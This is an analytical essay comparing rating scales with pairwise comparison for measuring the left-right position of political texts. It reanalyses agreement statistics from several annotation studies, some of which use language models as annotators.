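Harry Upshaw had offered a different explanation in 1962. In his account, judges fit the scale to a range that takes in both the statements and their own position. Suppose that positions run from 0 to 100, but the statements in a study only go up to 80. A judge at 50 spreads the eleven piles over the range from 0 to 80. A judge at 100 keeps room at the top for their own view and spreads the piles from 0 to 100. In the simplest version,

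pile = 1 + 10 · (position / top of the judge's range)

The judge at 50 puts a statement at 40 in pile 6 and a statement at 80 in pile 11. The judge at 100 puts them in piles 5 and 9. These piles are lower only because the judge at 100 has used a longer scale, although that judge seems to be pushing the statements away.

Upshaw tested the idea by leaving out statements from part of the range. *An investigation into perverting influences in category assessment scales* (Swindell, 1972) reports that when the missing statements represented the judge's own position, the ratings stayed close to those for the full set. When the missing statements were at an extreme the judge did not hold, ratings of the remaining statements moved towards the gap. This would be expected if judges' own positions hold their end of the range in place. Some of the results didn't fit, and Melvin Manis argued in 1964 that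 an account like Sherif's could explain them, given that most of Upshaw's participants were at the favourable end. In a 1965 reanalysis, Upshaw maintained that judges differed in their "judgemental language" and that this did not invalidate the scale values.

Upshaw thought that Hovland and Sherif found displacement because some of their participants held views beyond the range of Hinckley's statements. LaFave and Sherif replied that their own set included extreme views at both ends, so hardly anyone could have been outside it. But this reply depends on their evidence of displacement, which was only scatter. Sherif also observed that participants often protested, unprompted, that the scale did not extend far enough, which gives Upshaw some support.

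How well ratings can be corrected depends on which of the two explanations holds. A longer range changes a judge's shift and stretch, which a method like Aldrich and McKelvey's can estimate and remove. Sherif's displacement bends the scale in the middle. In the example with statements A to K, even the best shift and stretch would leave the committed group's value for F about one pile too low. Comparison works under both explanations, as long as the statements keep their order.

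Later researchers doubted that either explanation was complete. *The effects of judges' attitudes on ratings of attitude statements* (1971) argues that models borrowed from the psychology of perception, including the range–frequency model, cannot satisfactorily explain how judges rate such statements. An alternative, *accentuation theory*, emphasises the words on the scale. In *Polarization and preference for judgmental labels* (1979), 105 Dutch conscripts rated 28 statements about drug use on two types of scale. Their ratings were further apart when the statements they approved of belonged at the end with the more approving label. *Evaluative implications of the response language and the judgment of attitude statements* reports considerable support for accentuation theory in a test against Upshaw's and Sherif's theories.

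On this theory, a left-wing judge would spread political texts further apart on a scale from "compassionate" to "selfish" than on one from "irresponsible" to "prudent". "Left" and "right" are milder but still not neutral for everyone. If the labels only change how far apart a judge spreads the texts, comparing texts instead of rating them removes that effect too.

### Distortions that change the order

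Sherif describes an experiment in which people's circumstances changed how they grouped prices but could hardly have changed how they ordered them. Carolyn Sherif asked people to sort 100 cards, numbered from 1 to 100, into as many groups as they liked. People who saw plain numbers grouped them by the decimal system. Others saw the same numbers with dollar signs and had to treat them as clothing prices. Their groups reflected their income and social standing, because they had different ideas of what was cheap or expensive. But rich and poor shoppers both know that $60 is more than $40. If political judgements worked like this, comparison would entirely remove the effect of the judge's background.

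Sherif recalls a 1908 observation that people ordered weights by heaviness but pieces of music by their own preferences. Ideological judgements could resemble either case. Hovland and Sherif found that strong views changed where judges placed neutral or ambiguous statements but not sharply worded ones, which suggests that some ideological judgements resemble those about music. Strong views can therefore reverse the order of two statements that would otherwise be placed close together.

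On a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right), a clear statement such as "Cut income tax by one percentage point" might belong at 55, and a vague one such as "Families deserve a fair deal" at 50. A committed left-winger who suspects the vague statement is a conservative slogan might read it as 62, while a committed right-winger who suspects it is a socialist one might read it as 38. If both read the clear statement as 55, they will disagree about which statement is further right. If their suspicion changes how they read the vague statement, they will disagree in the same way when comparing the two directly. If it affects only which pile they choose when sorting statements along the scale, a comparison will avoid the problem. Sorting experiments can't easily distinguish between these possibilities, because researchers see only the chosen pile.

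Hinckley's data offer a clue to how much of the difference between groups preserved the order of the statements. Besides the correlation, he published the *correlation ratio*, which measures how well any curve, not just a straight line, predicts one group's scale values from another's. If two groups order the statements the same way but stretch different parts of the scale, a curve should fit well. For the hostile white students and the Black students, a straight line leaves 12.6% of the variance unexplained, and a curve leaves 9.4% or 10.3%, depending on which group's values are predicted. Such stretching therefore accounts for at most about a quarter of the mismatch. The rest comes from sampling error and from individual statements that one group placed higher than the other did. If that remainder is spread evenly along the scale, the two groups would put roughly one pair of statements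 in ten in opposite orders, or more than 600 of the 6,441 pairs that 114 statements form.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain all of the differences between the groups. For the two white groups, the probable error of a scale value was about 0.11 of a pile, so sampling error alone would produce differences with a standard deviation of about 0.24. The actual standard deviation was 0.55. Even these two groups, whose values correlated at 0.98, therefore seem to have disagreed about particular statements.

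It is harder to say how far such disagreements came from the judges' politics. Hinckley noted that two judges with the same attitude might still differ, because one might see eating with a Black person as the height of social recognition while the other lived where it was customary. This can change the order of the statements, since it affects only one of them. LaFave and Sherif's scale had a related problem, because a Black separatist could be strongly pro-Black and also favour segregation. Comparison can't remove this conflict between definitions either.

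The near-perfect agreement on the order of Hinckley's 32 chosen statements suggests that careful selection can avoid many reversals. He discarded ambiguous statements before the sorting began, and Thurstone's method then favours those that judges place consistently. Annotators of real political texts, by contrast, have to judge whatever politicians wrote, including the vague passages that Hovland and Sherif's findings suggest are most open to distortion.

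Psychologists also disagreed about whether to use comparisons to measure attitudes. Lee Cronbach's 1950 review, summarised by Swindell, recommended forced choices or paired comparisons wherever possible, to limit the influence of people's response habits. Sherif thought comparisons missed the most important information, because they show how finely a person can discriminate between two statements but not where the person stops accepting statements and starts rejecting them. People who face discrimination in housing, work and school will find all three unacceptable, and asking them to rank the three first would obscure that. His objection matters for a study of judges' attitudes, but less for a researcher who wants the positions of the texts. Even then, if judges' limits of tolerance differ with their politics, that is useful evidence that they draw the line between left and right in different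 places.

### Party names

A party's name can influence a judge much as a vague slogan can, because it suggests what the text probably means. In van der Velden and colleagues' study, participants found a stance in vague sentences only slightly more often when they could see the party's name. The study counted how often people found any stance, so it doesn't show how far a party's name shifts their placement of a text to the left or right.

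Comparing two texts removes the effect of a party's name only if both texts shift by the same amount. Suppose a judge reads everything from a left-wing party as 10 points further left than it would seem without the name. Two texts from that party keep their order because both move by 10 points. But if only one text comes from the party, the gap changes by 10 points. If that text would otherwise seem 5 points to the right of a rival's, it now appears 5 points to its left, and the judge wrongly picks it as the further left of the two. The irrelevant feature in Narimanzadeh and colleagues' simulation biased comparisons in the same way.

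When the party name is visible, a rating of a single text contains the same 10-point error. Correcting for the judge's shift and stretch won't remove the error, because it affects only one party's texts. Hiding the names would help in both formats, although a judge who recognises a party's slogans may still guess who wrote the text.

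## Whether the reported rise in agreement is partly a change of statistic

Much of the most recent evidence for comparing political texts comes from Robinson and colleagues, who studied arguments made on *Question Time*, a BBC political debate programme. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.305 for arguments judged one at a time and 0.889 for arguments judged in pairs. They conclude that people struggle to place arguments on an ideological scale but can compare them reliably. That may be true, but the two figures don't show it, because no annotator placed an argument on a scale. The figures also come from different questions about different sets of arguments, and the second describes pooled rankings, not individual people's answers.

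### The two tasks

In the first task, 600 online workers each read five arguments and said whether they were political. Three people judged each of the 1,000 arguments. Only the language models in the study scored arguments from 0 (left) to 100 (right). The alpha of 0.305 therefore measures how far the workers agreed on whether an argument was political. Two people could disagree about whether a remark about hospitals is political, because one of them expects a mention of policy, and still place it at the same point between left and right.

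The second task used 100 arguments that all three annotators had called political. For each of 934 pairs, three people said which argument was more left-wing and three said which was more right-wing, with draws allowed. Robinson and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the answers to each question into a ranking, then reversed the left-wing ranking and compared it with the right-wing one.

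| | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.305 | 0.889 |
| Question | Is this argument political? | Which argument is more left-wing (or right-wing)? |
| Arguments | 1,000, including 200 that divided the models | 100, all unanimously labelled political |
| What alpha compares | One person's answer with another's | One pooled ranking with another |
| Answers behind each side | 1 | 2,802 |
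| Version of alpha | Nominal | Ordinal |

The 200 arguments that divided the models did little to lower the first figure. Without them, alpha was still only 0.317.

### Agreement between single judges on pairs

Robinson and colleagues don't report how often two people gave the same answer about a pair, but their table of distinct answers lets readers calculate it.

| Answers from the three people | "More left-wing" | "More right-wing" |
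|---|---|---|
| All the same | 27.9% | 22.5% |
| Two distinct answers | 57.3% | 62.8% |
| All different | 14.8% | 14.7% |

If all three people gave the same answer, any two of them match. If they gave two distinct answers, they split two to one, and a randomly chosen two of them match a third of the time. If all three answers differ, nobody matches. Two random annotators therefore matched on

0.279 + 0.573/3 = 0.470

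of the pairs for the left-wing wording, or 47%, and on 43% for the right-wing wording. With three options, used equally often, they would have matched on 33% by chance.

The same calculation works for the yes/no task. All three annotators agreed on 48.5% of the arguments and split two to one on the rest, so two annotators picked at random gave the same answer 66% of the time. Chance alone would produce 50% if they used both answers equally often. Correcting for chance, as alpha does, gives 0.31 for the yes/no task, close to the published alpha of 0.305, and 0.21 and 0.15 for the pairs. By this measure, individual annotators agreed less about which argument was further left or right than about whether an argument was political.

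Assuming that judges use the three options equally favours the comparisons, because 33% is the lowest chance match possible with three options. If judges declared a draw 20% of the time and split their other answers evenly between the two arguments, the chance match would be 36% and the corrected figures would fall to 0.17 and 0.12.

But this calculation is also harsh, because it treats a draw and a win as a complete mismatch, although two people who give those answers are closer than two who pick opposite winners. Ordinal alpha allows for this. The table doesn't show how many of the splits involved a draw, so it gives only an upper limit on ordinal alpha. Suppose every two-to-one split consisted of two votes for one argument and one draw, and no pair was unanimously a draw. If each side won equally often overall, ordinal alpha would be about 0.55 for the left-wing wording and 0.52 for the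 right-wing one. Any other mix of splits would lower it. Agreement between single judges might therefore have been better or worse than in the yes/no task, depending on how one counts draws, but it was well below 0.889.

### How much pooling can add

Each wording produced 2,802 comparisons of 100 arguments. Since every comparison involves two arguments, each argument took part in about 56. That is more than the ten per item that Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) found to be generally enough in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, where they analysed 101 sets of comparisons from a range of disciplines.

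Pooling the yes/no answers would have raised their reliability too. If 28 people had judged each argument, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that the share of "political" answers would have had a reliability of

28 × 0.305 / (1 + 27 × 0.305) = 0.92

With 56 people it would have been 0.96, and both figures are higher than 0.889. Pooling alone could therefore produce a rise as large as the one that Robinson and colleagues attribute to comparison. The figures don't show that people are better at recognising political arguments than at ordering them, since the arguments differed too.

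An experiment on word similarity shows a comparable rise in agreement with no change of format. For *k-Rater Reliability*, online workers rated how similar the two words in each of 353 pairs were, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers collected two complete sets of ratings, each with 13 ratings per pair. Alpha was 0.574 when they compared single ratings from the two sets and 0.940 when they compared averages of 13. The workers, the scale and the statistic were the same for both figures.

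Comparisons show the same gap between individuals and groups. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) used best–worst choice to measure how positive 3,207 words and phrases are, with ten people answering each question. Individual answers matched the most common answer 80% of the time. When the researchers split the ten answers at random into two halves and ranked the terms from each half, the two rankings correlated at 0.98. Setting that 0.98 beside the agreement of single judges on a slider would make the comparison method look far better than it is.

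### How much the statistic can change

*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) shows how much measured agreement can depend on the choice of statistic. Three Bangla speakers rated, from 1 to 5, how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. All the figures below come from the same 6,960 ratings. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between items.

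| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation between two judges | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| Intraclass correlation, single ratings | 0.116 |
| Intraclass correlation, averages of three | 0.282 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.014 |

The judges' average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and these differences lower alpha but not Pearson's correlation. For one pair of judges, Pearson's correlation was 0.166 and alpha was −0.109, which indicates less agreement than expected by chance.

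Ordinal alpha normally counts these differences, but it couldn't do so for the *Question Time* rankings. Each ranking uses the positions from 1 to 100 once, so neither can lie further right than the other or spread its values more widely. In this special case, ordinal alpha is almost the same as Spearman's rank correlation. For two rankings of 100 items without ties,

1 − alpha = 0.995 × (1 − Spearman's correlation)

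Ruth's and Sam's ratings always differed by 20 points and had an ordinal alpha of 0.41, but their rankings would have had an alpha of 1. Alpha therefore measures different things for ratings and rankings, even with the same version of the formula. Two rankings with a rank correlation of 0.89 will still typically put about one pair in seven in opposite orders.

The number of possible answers also affects agreement. In the experiment on paintings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, all five experts gave the same answer for 42.4% of pairs, but the same score for only 5.7% of individual paintings. There were three possible answers for a pair and five for a painting. The researchers then used each expert's ratings to determine which painting in each pair the expert had scored higher, or whether the two were tied. On this measure, the experts' ratings agreed unanimously for 28.7% of pairs.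 Direct comparison still produced more agreement, but the gap was nearly two-thirds smaller.

### How far apart the paired items are

Agreement on pairs also depends on which pairs the researchers choose. In Thurstone's model, suppose that each judge's impression of each text has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and that judges can't declare a draw. If the texts are a distance d apart, the probability p that a judge puts them in the right order is the part of the normal curve below d/√2. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is

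p² + (1 − p)²

| Distance between texts | One judge is right | Two judges agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 54% |
| 1 | 76% | 64% |
| 2 | 92% | 86% |
| 3 | 98% | 97% |

The judges are equally accurate in every row. A researcher could report 54% or 86% agreement for the same people by choosing pairs that are 0.5 or 2 apart. Pooling judgments also raises agreement. If the texts are 0.5 apart, the majority verdicts of two groups of 25 judges agree about 86% of the time.

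Real judgements often follow this pattern. Kiritchenko and Mohammad scored their terms from −1 to 1 and plotted agreement about which of two terms was more positive against the difference between the terms' scores. They could say with 99.9% confidence that agreement was better than chance only when the scores differed by at least 0.069. *ReFigBench* (2026) reports a similar result for an automated judge of scientific figures that AI systems had rebuilt as editable slides. The judge picked the same figure as a human annotator 72.4% of the time when the human had a preference, but only 46.7% of the time when its own scores for the two figures were less than two points apart.

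Whether agreement rises with distance depends on how researchers measure distance. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, had ten people say whether each argument was good enough to use in a speech, and turned the answers into two scores from 0 to 1. One score was an average that gave more weight to reliable annotators, and the other was a statistical model's estimate of the probability that the argument was good. For each scoring method, they then asked seven people to compare arguments in pairs, and discarded pairs on which fewer than 70% agreed.

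| Difference in scores | Discarded, weighted average | Discarded, statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | 15% | 15% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 13% | 23% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 6% | 14% |
| Over 0.75 | 3% | 13% |

With the weighted average, people disagreed less as the difference grew. With the statistical model, which pushed most scores towards 0 or 1, disagreement did not fall steadily. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found no rise in agreement when a language model's earlier comparisons set the distances, perhaps because a gap that is large for a model is not always large for people. Two people agreed about which argument was more persuasive on 58.4% of pairs with a small gap, 51.5% with a medium gap and 58.3% with a large one.

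Robinson and colleagues also used language models to choose their pairs. They grouped the arguments into ten-point bands by their average score from 12 models, then took 318 pairs from within a band and 616 from different bands, so about a third of the pairs were close together on the models' scale. If the arguments were spread fairly evenly over the bands, random selection would have taken around 12% of pairs from within a band. The extra close pairs probably lowered agreement between single judges, so the 47% and 43% calculated earlier shouldn't be taken as typical of political comparisons.

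Their choice of arguments probably had the opposite effect on the pooled rankings. They spread the 100 arguments across the range of model scores, so many of them were far apart. *Comparative judgement in education research* notes that comparison gives more reliable results when the items are more varied. The same 934 pairs could therefore have given modest agreement between individuals and high agreement between rankings, even without the effect of pooling.

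### An earlier case of the same problem

An earlier study also found higher agreement on pairs of arguments than on single ones. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) asked annotators whether they would recommend that a friend use an argument in a speech, and separately which of two arguments most people would prefer. Average kappa was 0.10 for the yes/no question and 0.42 for the comparisons.

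Much of this gap could come from the design. Toledo and colleagues were building training data for a classifier, so they picked pairs that were likely to have a clear winner. The share of "yes" answers had to differ by at least 0.2 between the two arguments, which excluded the closest pairs. They also removed annotators whose kappa in the comparison task was below 0.15, which raises the average for that task. In the yes/no task, they removed annotators for poor agreement about which side an argument supported rather than about its quality. The two tasks also asked different questions, one about the annotator's own recommendation and the other about what most people would prefer.

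Toledo and colleagues also measured how reproducible each method's pooled results were. The share of votes for the first argument in a pair correlated at 0.81 between two rounds of comparisons, while the share of "yes" answers correlated at 0.53 between two halves of the annotators. But each pair had about 16 votes per round, whereas each argument had only about seven per half. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that 16 votes per argument would have raised 0.53 to about 0.7. The pairs in the second round also came from a set that excluded those on which fewer than 70% of the annotators had agreed. The remaining gap may reflect a real advantage for comparison, but it is much smaller than the raw gap.

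### The figures for language models

Robinson and colleagues present a second contrast in their abstract, between people and models. They describe agreement as moderate for single arguments (alpha of 0.578) and substantially stronger for rankings (0.86 for the best model).

The abstract gives 0.578 as human–model agreement, but the results section gives it as agreement among the models, on the 800 arguments they had confidently labelled political or not political. On those arguments, median agreement between models and humans was 0.424, and on the 200 that divided the models it was negative. Using 0.424 instead of 0.578 would make the contrast with 0.86 look larger. But as with the figures for humans, the comparison would be between a yes/no question about political content and rankings from left to right.

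The 0.86 covers only the pairs on which the humans and a group of 12 models each gave at least 75% of the wins to one side. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which achieved that score, scored 0.73 when Robinson and colleagues used all the pairs. Leaving out the pairs that people disagreed about makes it easier for any ranking to match theirs. Across all pairs, individual models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, and averages over several models reached about 0.80.

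The models were much worse at predicting the human verdict on each pair. Across all pairs, the averages over several models had F1 scores of 0.58 to 0.62, compared with 0.50 for guessing. A model can get many close pairs wrong and still get the overall order roughly right, just as individual people can disagree about many pairs while their pooled rankings match. These errors matter less to a researcher ordering a large collection than to one who needs the correct answer for a particular pair.

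### What the *Question Time* study does show

The study does provide good evidence that groups of people share a left–right order for these arguments, and the two opposite wordings make it stronger. Thurstone worried that judges might forget the question and go by what they liked. If the *Question Time* annotators had always picked the argument they found more objectionable, the same arguments would have ranked as more left-wing under one wording and more right-wing under the other. After Robinson and colleagues reversed one ranking, the two rankings would have been opposites. An alpha of 0.889 rules this out as a general explanation.

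The study also shows that language models can recover much of the order from absolute scores, since the models scored each argument separately. This is useful for researchers with thousands of texts. People might do equally well if enough of them rated each argument and the researchers averaged their ratings, but Robinson and colleagues didn't test this.

### Conditions for a fair test

A test of whether comparison makes people agree more would need to hold five things constant:

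- Judges should see the same items in both tasks. The pairs should be a random sample, or the researchers should report agreement separately for close and distant pairs.
- The same judges should do both tasks, or the researchers should assign people to the tasks at random. The rules for excluding careless judges should also be the same.
- Both tasks should ask about the same quality, such as how far right a text is, with the same definition or with none.
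- Researchers should compare single judges with single judges, or groups with groups that have spent the same amount of time or given the same number of answers.
- They should calculate the same statistic from the same kind of result, either rankings of the items or verdicts on pairs.

Researchers can measure agreement under rating and comparing with the same statistic. For groups, they can rank the items by each method and measure how closely the rankings from two sets of judges match, as in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017). For individuals, they can convert each judge's ratings into comparisons between pairs of items, as a study of paintings did.

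Robinson and colleagues' design would need only one more task to meet these conditions for groups. Two new groups of people from the same pool could each rate the same 100 arguments from 0 (left) to 100 (right), with 28 ratings per argument in each group. Each group would give 2,800 ratings, almost exactly the number of answers for each wording of the comparison task. They could then rank the arguments by average rating within each group and compare the alpha between the two rankings with 0.889.

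## Experiments that used both methods on the same items

Several research teams have had people both rate and compare the same items. Most used items with no political content, such as paintings, translations and legal advice, and few of the experiments meet every condition for a fair test. These experiments are still the best guide to how much agreement a project could gain by switching from ratings to comparisons.

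### Political texts

In *A Pairwise Comparison Framework for Fast, Flexible, and Reliable Human Coding*, Carlson and Montgomery (2017) had online workers compare political texts two at a time and combined the answers into a measure. They validated the method on advertisements for US Senate candidates and on the State Department's human rights reports. In *Sorting Algorithms for Qualitative Data to Recover Latent Dimensions with Crowdsourced Judgments*, Honaker, Berkman and colleagues (2014) measured US states' welfare eligibility rules. They adapted computer sorting algorithms, which compare two items at a time, by having people make the comparisons.

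Validation of this kind can show that comparisons produce a sensible measure, but not whether the same people would have agreed less if they had rated the texts. Respect for human rights and access to welfare also differ from a text's left-right position.

Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018), in *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*, did use both methods on a political scale. They took 150 propositions from a collection based on comments on political blogs, many of them as blunt as "democrats are corrupt". Online workers placed each one between very conservative (0) and very liberal (100), and Sakaguchi and Van Durme tested three methods:

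- In direct rating, workers saw one proposition at a time, and ten workers scored each proposition.
- In the ranking method, workers saw five propositions on one screen and ranked and scored them, but the analysis used only the order. Each screen therefore gave ten pairwise verdicts.
- The mixed method used the same kind of screen but kept the scores.

Sakaguchi and Van Durme compared each method's scores with the average of seven earlier ratings of each proposition on a five-step scale. The final scores from all three methods correlated with this average at above 0.9. The mixed method needed fewer judgements, with four per proposition doing about as well as six direct ratings. However, its software also chose which propositions to show next, favouring those with uncertain scores and grouping similar ones together. Direct rating did not select propositions this way, so the mixed method's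 advantage may have come from the choice of propositions as much as from showing five at once.

The direct raters' answers correlated with one another at 0.67. Sakaguchi and Van Durme give no such figure for the workers who saw five propositions at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether comparison raised agreement between individuals. The 0.67 is surprisingly high, because Sakaguchi and Van Durme had used placing a tweet between conservative and liberal, from 1 to 100, as an example of a task for which people may have no ready-made scale. The correlation was only 0.37 when their workers rated how common 150 English verbs are, which is a factual question. Slogans that praise or insult a party are probably much easier to place than most political text.

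The ranking method got the order right but not the distances.

| Proposition | Reference | Direct rating | Ranking | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the republicans are useless" | 100 | 91.7 | 75.8 | 91.9 |
| "hillary will win" | 78.6 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 86.4 |
| "ebola is a virus" | 50.0 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| "global warming is a religion" | 28.6 | 22.4 | 37.3 | 23.0 |
| "democrats are corrupt" | 0 | 7.1 | 29.9 | 7.4 |

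The ranking and mixed methods used the same kind of screen, so the narrow range of the ranking scores comes from discarding the workers' ratings. Stretching the scores afterwards would help with this set of propositions, which covers the whole scale, but not with a set that contained only liberal ones. However, the reference scores are average ratings, which favors any method that keeps ratings.

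### Agreement on paintings

Experiments outside politics have compared the two methods under more closely matched conditions. The fairest ones convert each judge's ratings into implied comparisons between pairs of items, which removes differences in where judges center their ratings and how widely they spread them. If direct comparisons still produce more agreement, the reason must be something else, such as judges changing how they use the scale during the session or the scale having too few steps.

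*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* describes the most thorough of these experiments, which used 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts for each category. The experts first rated the 50 paintings in their category from 1 to 5 on five aspects, including composition, coloration and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs on the same aspects.

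The experts were unanimous far more often in direct comparisons than in implied ones, but the difference looks smaller after correcting for chance. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.306 for the implied comparisons and 0.373 for the direct ones. Agreement was higher for direct comparisons in 12 of the 15 combinations of category and aspect.

The gap looks wider when the researchers turn each expert's answers into a ranking.

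| Measure | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Average Spearman correlation between two experts | 0.621 | 0.739 |
| Average Kendall correlation between two experts | 0.532 | 0.552 |
| Range of experts' Spearman correlations with the consensus | 0.714 to 0.870 | 0.777 to 0.923 |

But an expert's rating-based ranking depends on 50 answers per aspect, and the comparison-based ranking on 612. Each expert rated a painting once but compared it with about 24 others, so the comparison-based ranking benefits from combining many judgements of each painting by the same expert. The researchers describe the test with implied comparisons as a control for the number of judgements. It gives both methods 612 comparisons per aspect, but those for the rating method all come from the expert's 50 ratings.

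With those extra answers, comparing took the experts about 108 hours in total, while rating took about 7. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging the ratings of two experts would raise the correlation from 0.621 to about 0.77, higher than the 0.739 for comparisons. Doubling the number of raters would have taken about 7 more hours. The experts probably made more comparisons than they needed, because in a trial with a language model's verdicts the ranking settled well before 612 pairs. Even so, they could have compared only a small fraction of those pairs in the time that rating took.

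The five-step scale may explain part of the remaining gap. Even if an expert had spread 50 paintings evenly over the five steps, 225 of the 1,225 pairs would have tied. The usual version of Kendall's correlation adjusts for ties, which could be why it shows hardly any difference between the methods. A slider from 0 to 100 would produce fewer ties, so political annotators who use one might gain less from switching to comparisons.

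The order of the tasks may have favoured comparison, since the experts already knew the paintings when they compared them. But raters could consult reference paintings for each score, help that annotators of political texts often lack.

Comparison helped most with overall quality and "artistic conception", and least with coloration. This suggests that comparison is most useful when the criterion is vague, as left and right often are. But these experts had the same training and a written guide to each aspect. Comparison might help less when a criterion is vague because judges define it differently, since their comparisons will then differ too.

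### Agreement on captions and translations

In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight people do three tasks of ten questions each. They rated how well a caption fitted an image, compared two captioned images, and chose the better of two captions for one image. The researchers then inferred comparisons from the ratings.

| Task | Average quality gap within pairs | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
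|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, as implied comparisons | 1.39 | 85% | 0.69 |
| Comparing two captioned images | 2.57 | 95% | 0.85 |
| Comparing two captions for one image | 1.16 | 90% | 0.78 |

The quality gaps come from scores out of 5 in an existing dataset. Minni and colleagues give the average gaps for the two comparison tasks, and the figure for the ratings can be calculated from the scores of the ten items. The captioned images in the second task were much further apart in quality than the items people had rated, so the 95% is a poor measure of the benefit of comparing. The third task is a better match. Judges still agreed more in that task than in the ratings, even though its pairs were slightly closer in quality and Minni and colleagues left out implied comparisons in which a judge had given both items the same rating.

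The experiment is too small to show how large the benefit is. All the disagreement in the second task came from one person, who differed from the other seven on two questions. In the third task, four people each gave one unusual answer. The tasks also used different captions, and judging two captions against one image may be easier than judging captions for different images. Comparing was only slightly faster, at about 9.5 seconds per question versus 10.2 for rating.

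Professional translators gained even less from comparison. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three translators judge each machine translation in three ways. In the first, they marked the type and severity of each error in a single translation, and a formula turned the errors into a score. In the second, they marked errors the same way but with two translations side by side. In the third, they only said whether one of two translations was much better, better, or about the same as the other.

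Song and colleagues converted all the answers into verdicts about pairs (first better, equal or second better) and calculated Krippendorff's alpha.

| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Marking errors in two, side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

Choosing the better translation produced almost the same agreement as marking errors in one translation at a time, but took about 60% less time per translation. Agreement rose more, at least for German, when translators still marked errors but saw both translations side by side. One reason may be that they treated the two translations more consistently. When two translations from Chinese contained the same error, translators marked it the same way 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if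 they saw them side by side.

All six values of alpha are low partly because Song and colleagues deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality. They also started from a structured form of scoring rather than a simple rating, which may already have reduced differences between translators. A slider with no definition of left or right leaves more room for such differences. In both side-by-side tasks, agreement was highest for the shortest passages. Song and colleagues suspect that longer passages are more demanding to compare, which would also be a problem for projects that compare whole speeches or long paragraphs.

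The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study of chatbot replies gained about as little from comparing replies directly.

### Recovering a known order of quality

Agreement is useful only if the judges are right, so Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested whether judges recovered an order built into the material. They instructed a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. The levels differed in such things as precision, completeness and depth of analysis.

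Fifty-one lawyers then judged the answers. For some tasks, a lawyer scored all three answers with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that each add or subtract points. For others, the lawyer compared the three answers in pairs. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Measure | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| How often a lawyer put the higher-quality answer first | 54.2% | 66.9% |
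| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

In the first row, a tie between two rubric scores counts as half.

Pooling magnified a smaller difference between single judgements into the gap between 0.150 and 0.908. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels in a task. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time, but if each is right 54% of the time, that falls to about 64%. A ranking of three answers is also a coarse measure, because without ties its correlation with the intended order can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

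These results concern accuracy, not agreement. Yang and colleagues report that a lawyer's comparison matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, but they give no equivalent figure for the rubrics. The results also do not show that an overall rating from 0 to 100 would have done badly. On individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons between answers of different quality were ties, so the criteria may have missed the qualities that the researchers had varied.

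Length may also have guided the lawyers' comparisons, because the higher-quality answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues collected 300 more comparisons after rewriting the lower-quality answer to reverse which answer was longer. They estimated from these that about 66% of the advantage over chance was associated with length. If the same share applies to the overall accuracy of 66.9%, the rest of the advantage would raise accuracy only from 50% to about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%.

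This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, since a thorough legal answer often has to be long, and length may have raised the rubric scores too. But annotators can take shortcuts when they compare texts quickly. If they had to choose the more right-wing of two speeches in under a minute, they might look for words such as "border" and "tax", and agree well without considering what the speakers proposed.

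### Best–worst choice

The largest gain in agreement comes from an experiment on words. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad took the 3,207 words and phrases from their best–worst study and had online workers rate how positive each one is, from −4 to 4, twenty times. Both methods used the same total number of answers. Rankings from random halves of the answers correlated at 0.95 for ratings and 0.98 for best–worst choice.

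The difference was much larger for complicated phrases.

| Terms | Ratings | Best–worst choice |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Phrases with a modal verb, such as "might" or "should" | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a negation | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.17 | 0.79 |

Workers may have disagreed about whether "nothing wrong" is mildly positive or just not negative. The phrases in the last row also cover a narrow range, so differences in how workers use the scale can easily be larger than the differences between the phrases. Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged the ratings without correcting for each worker's shift or stretch, so the experiment doesn't show how corrected ratings would have compared.

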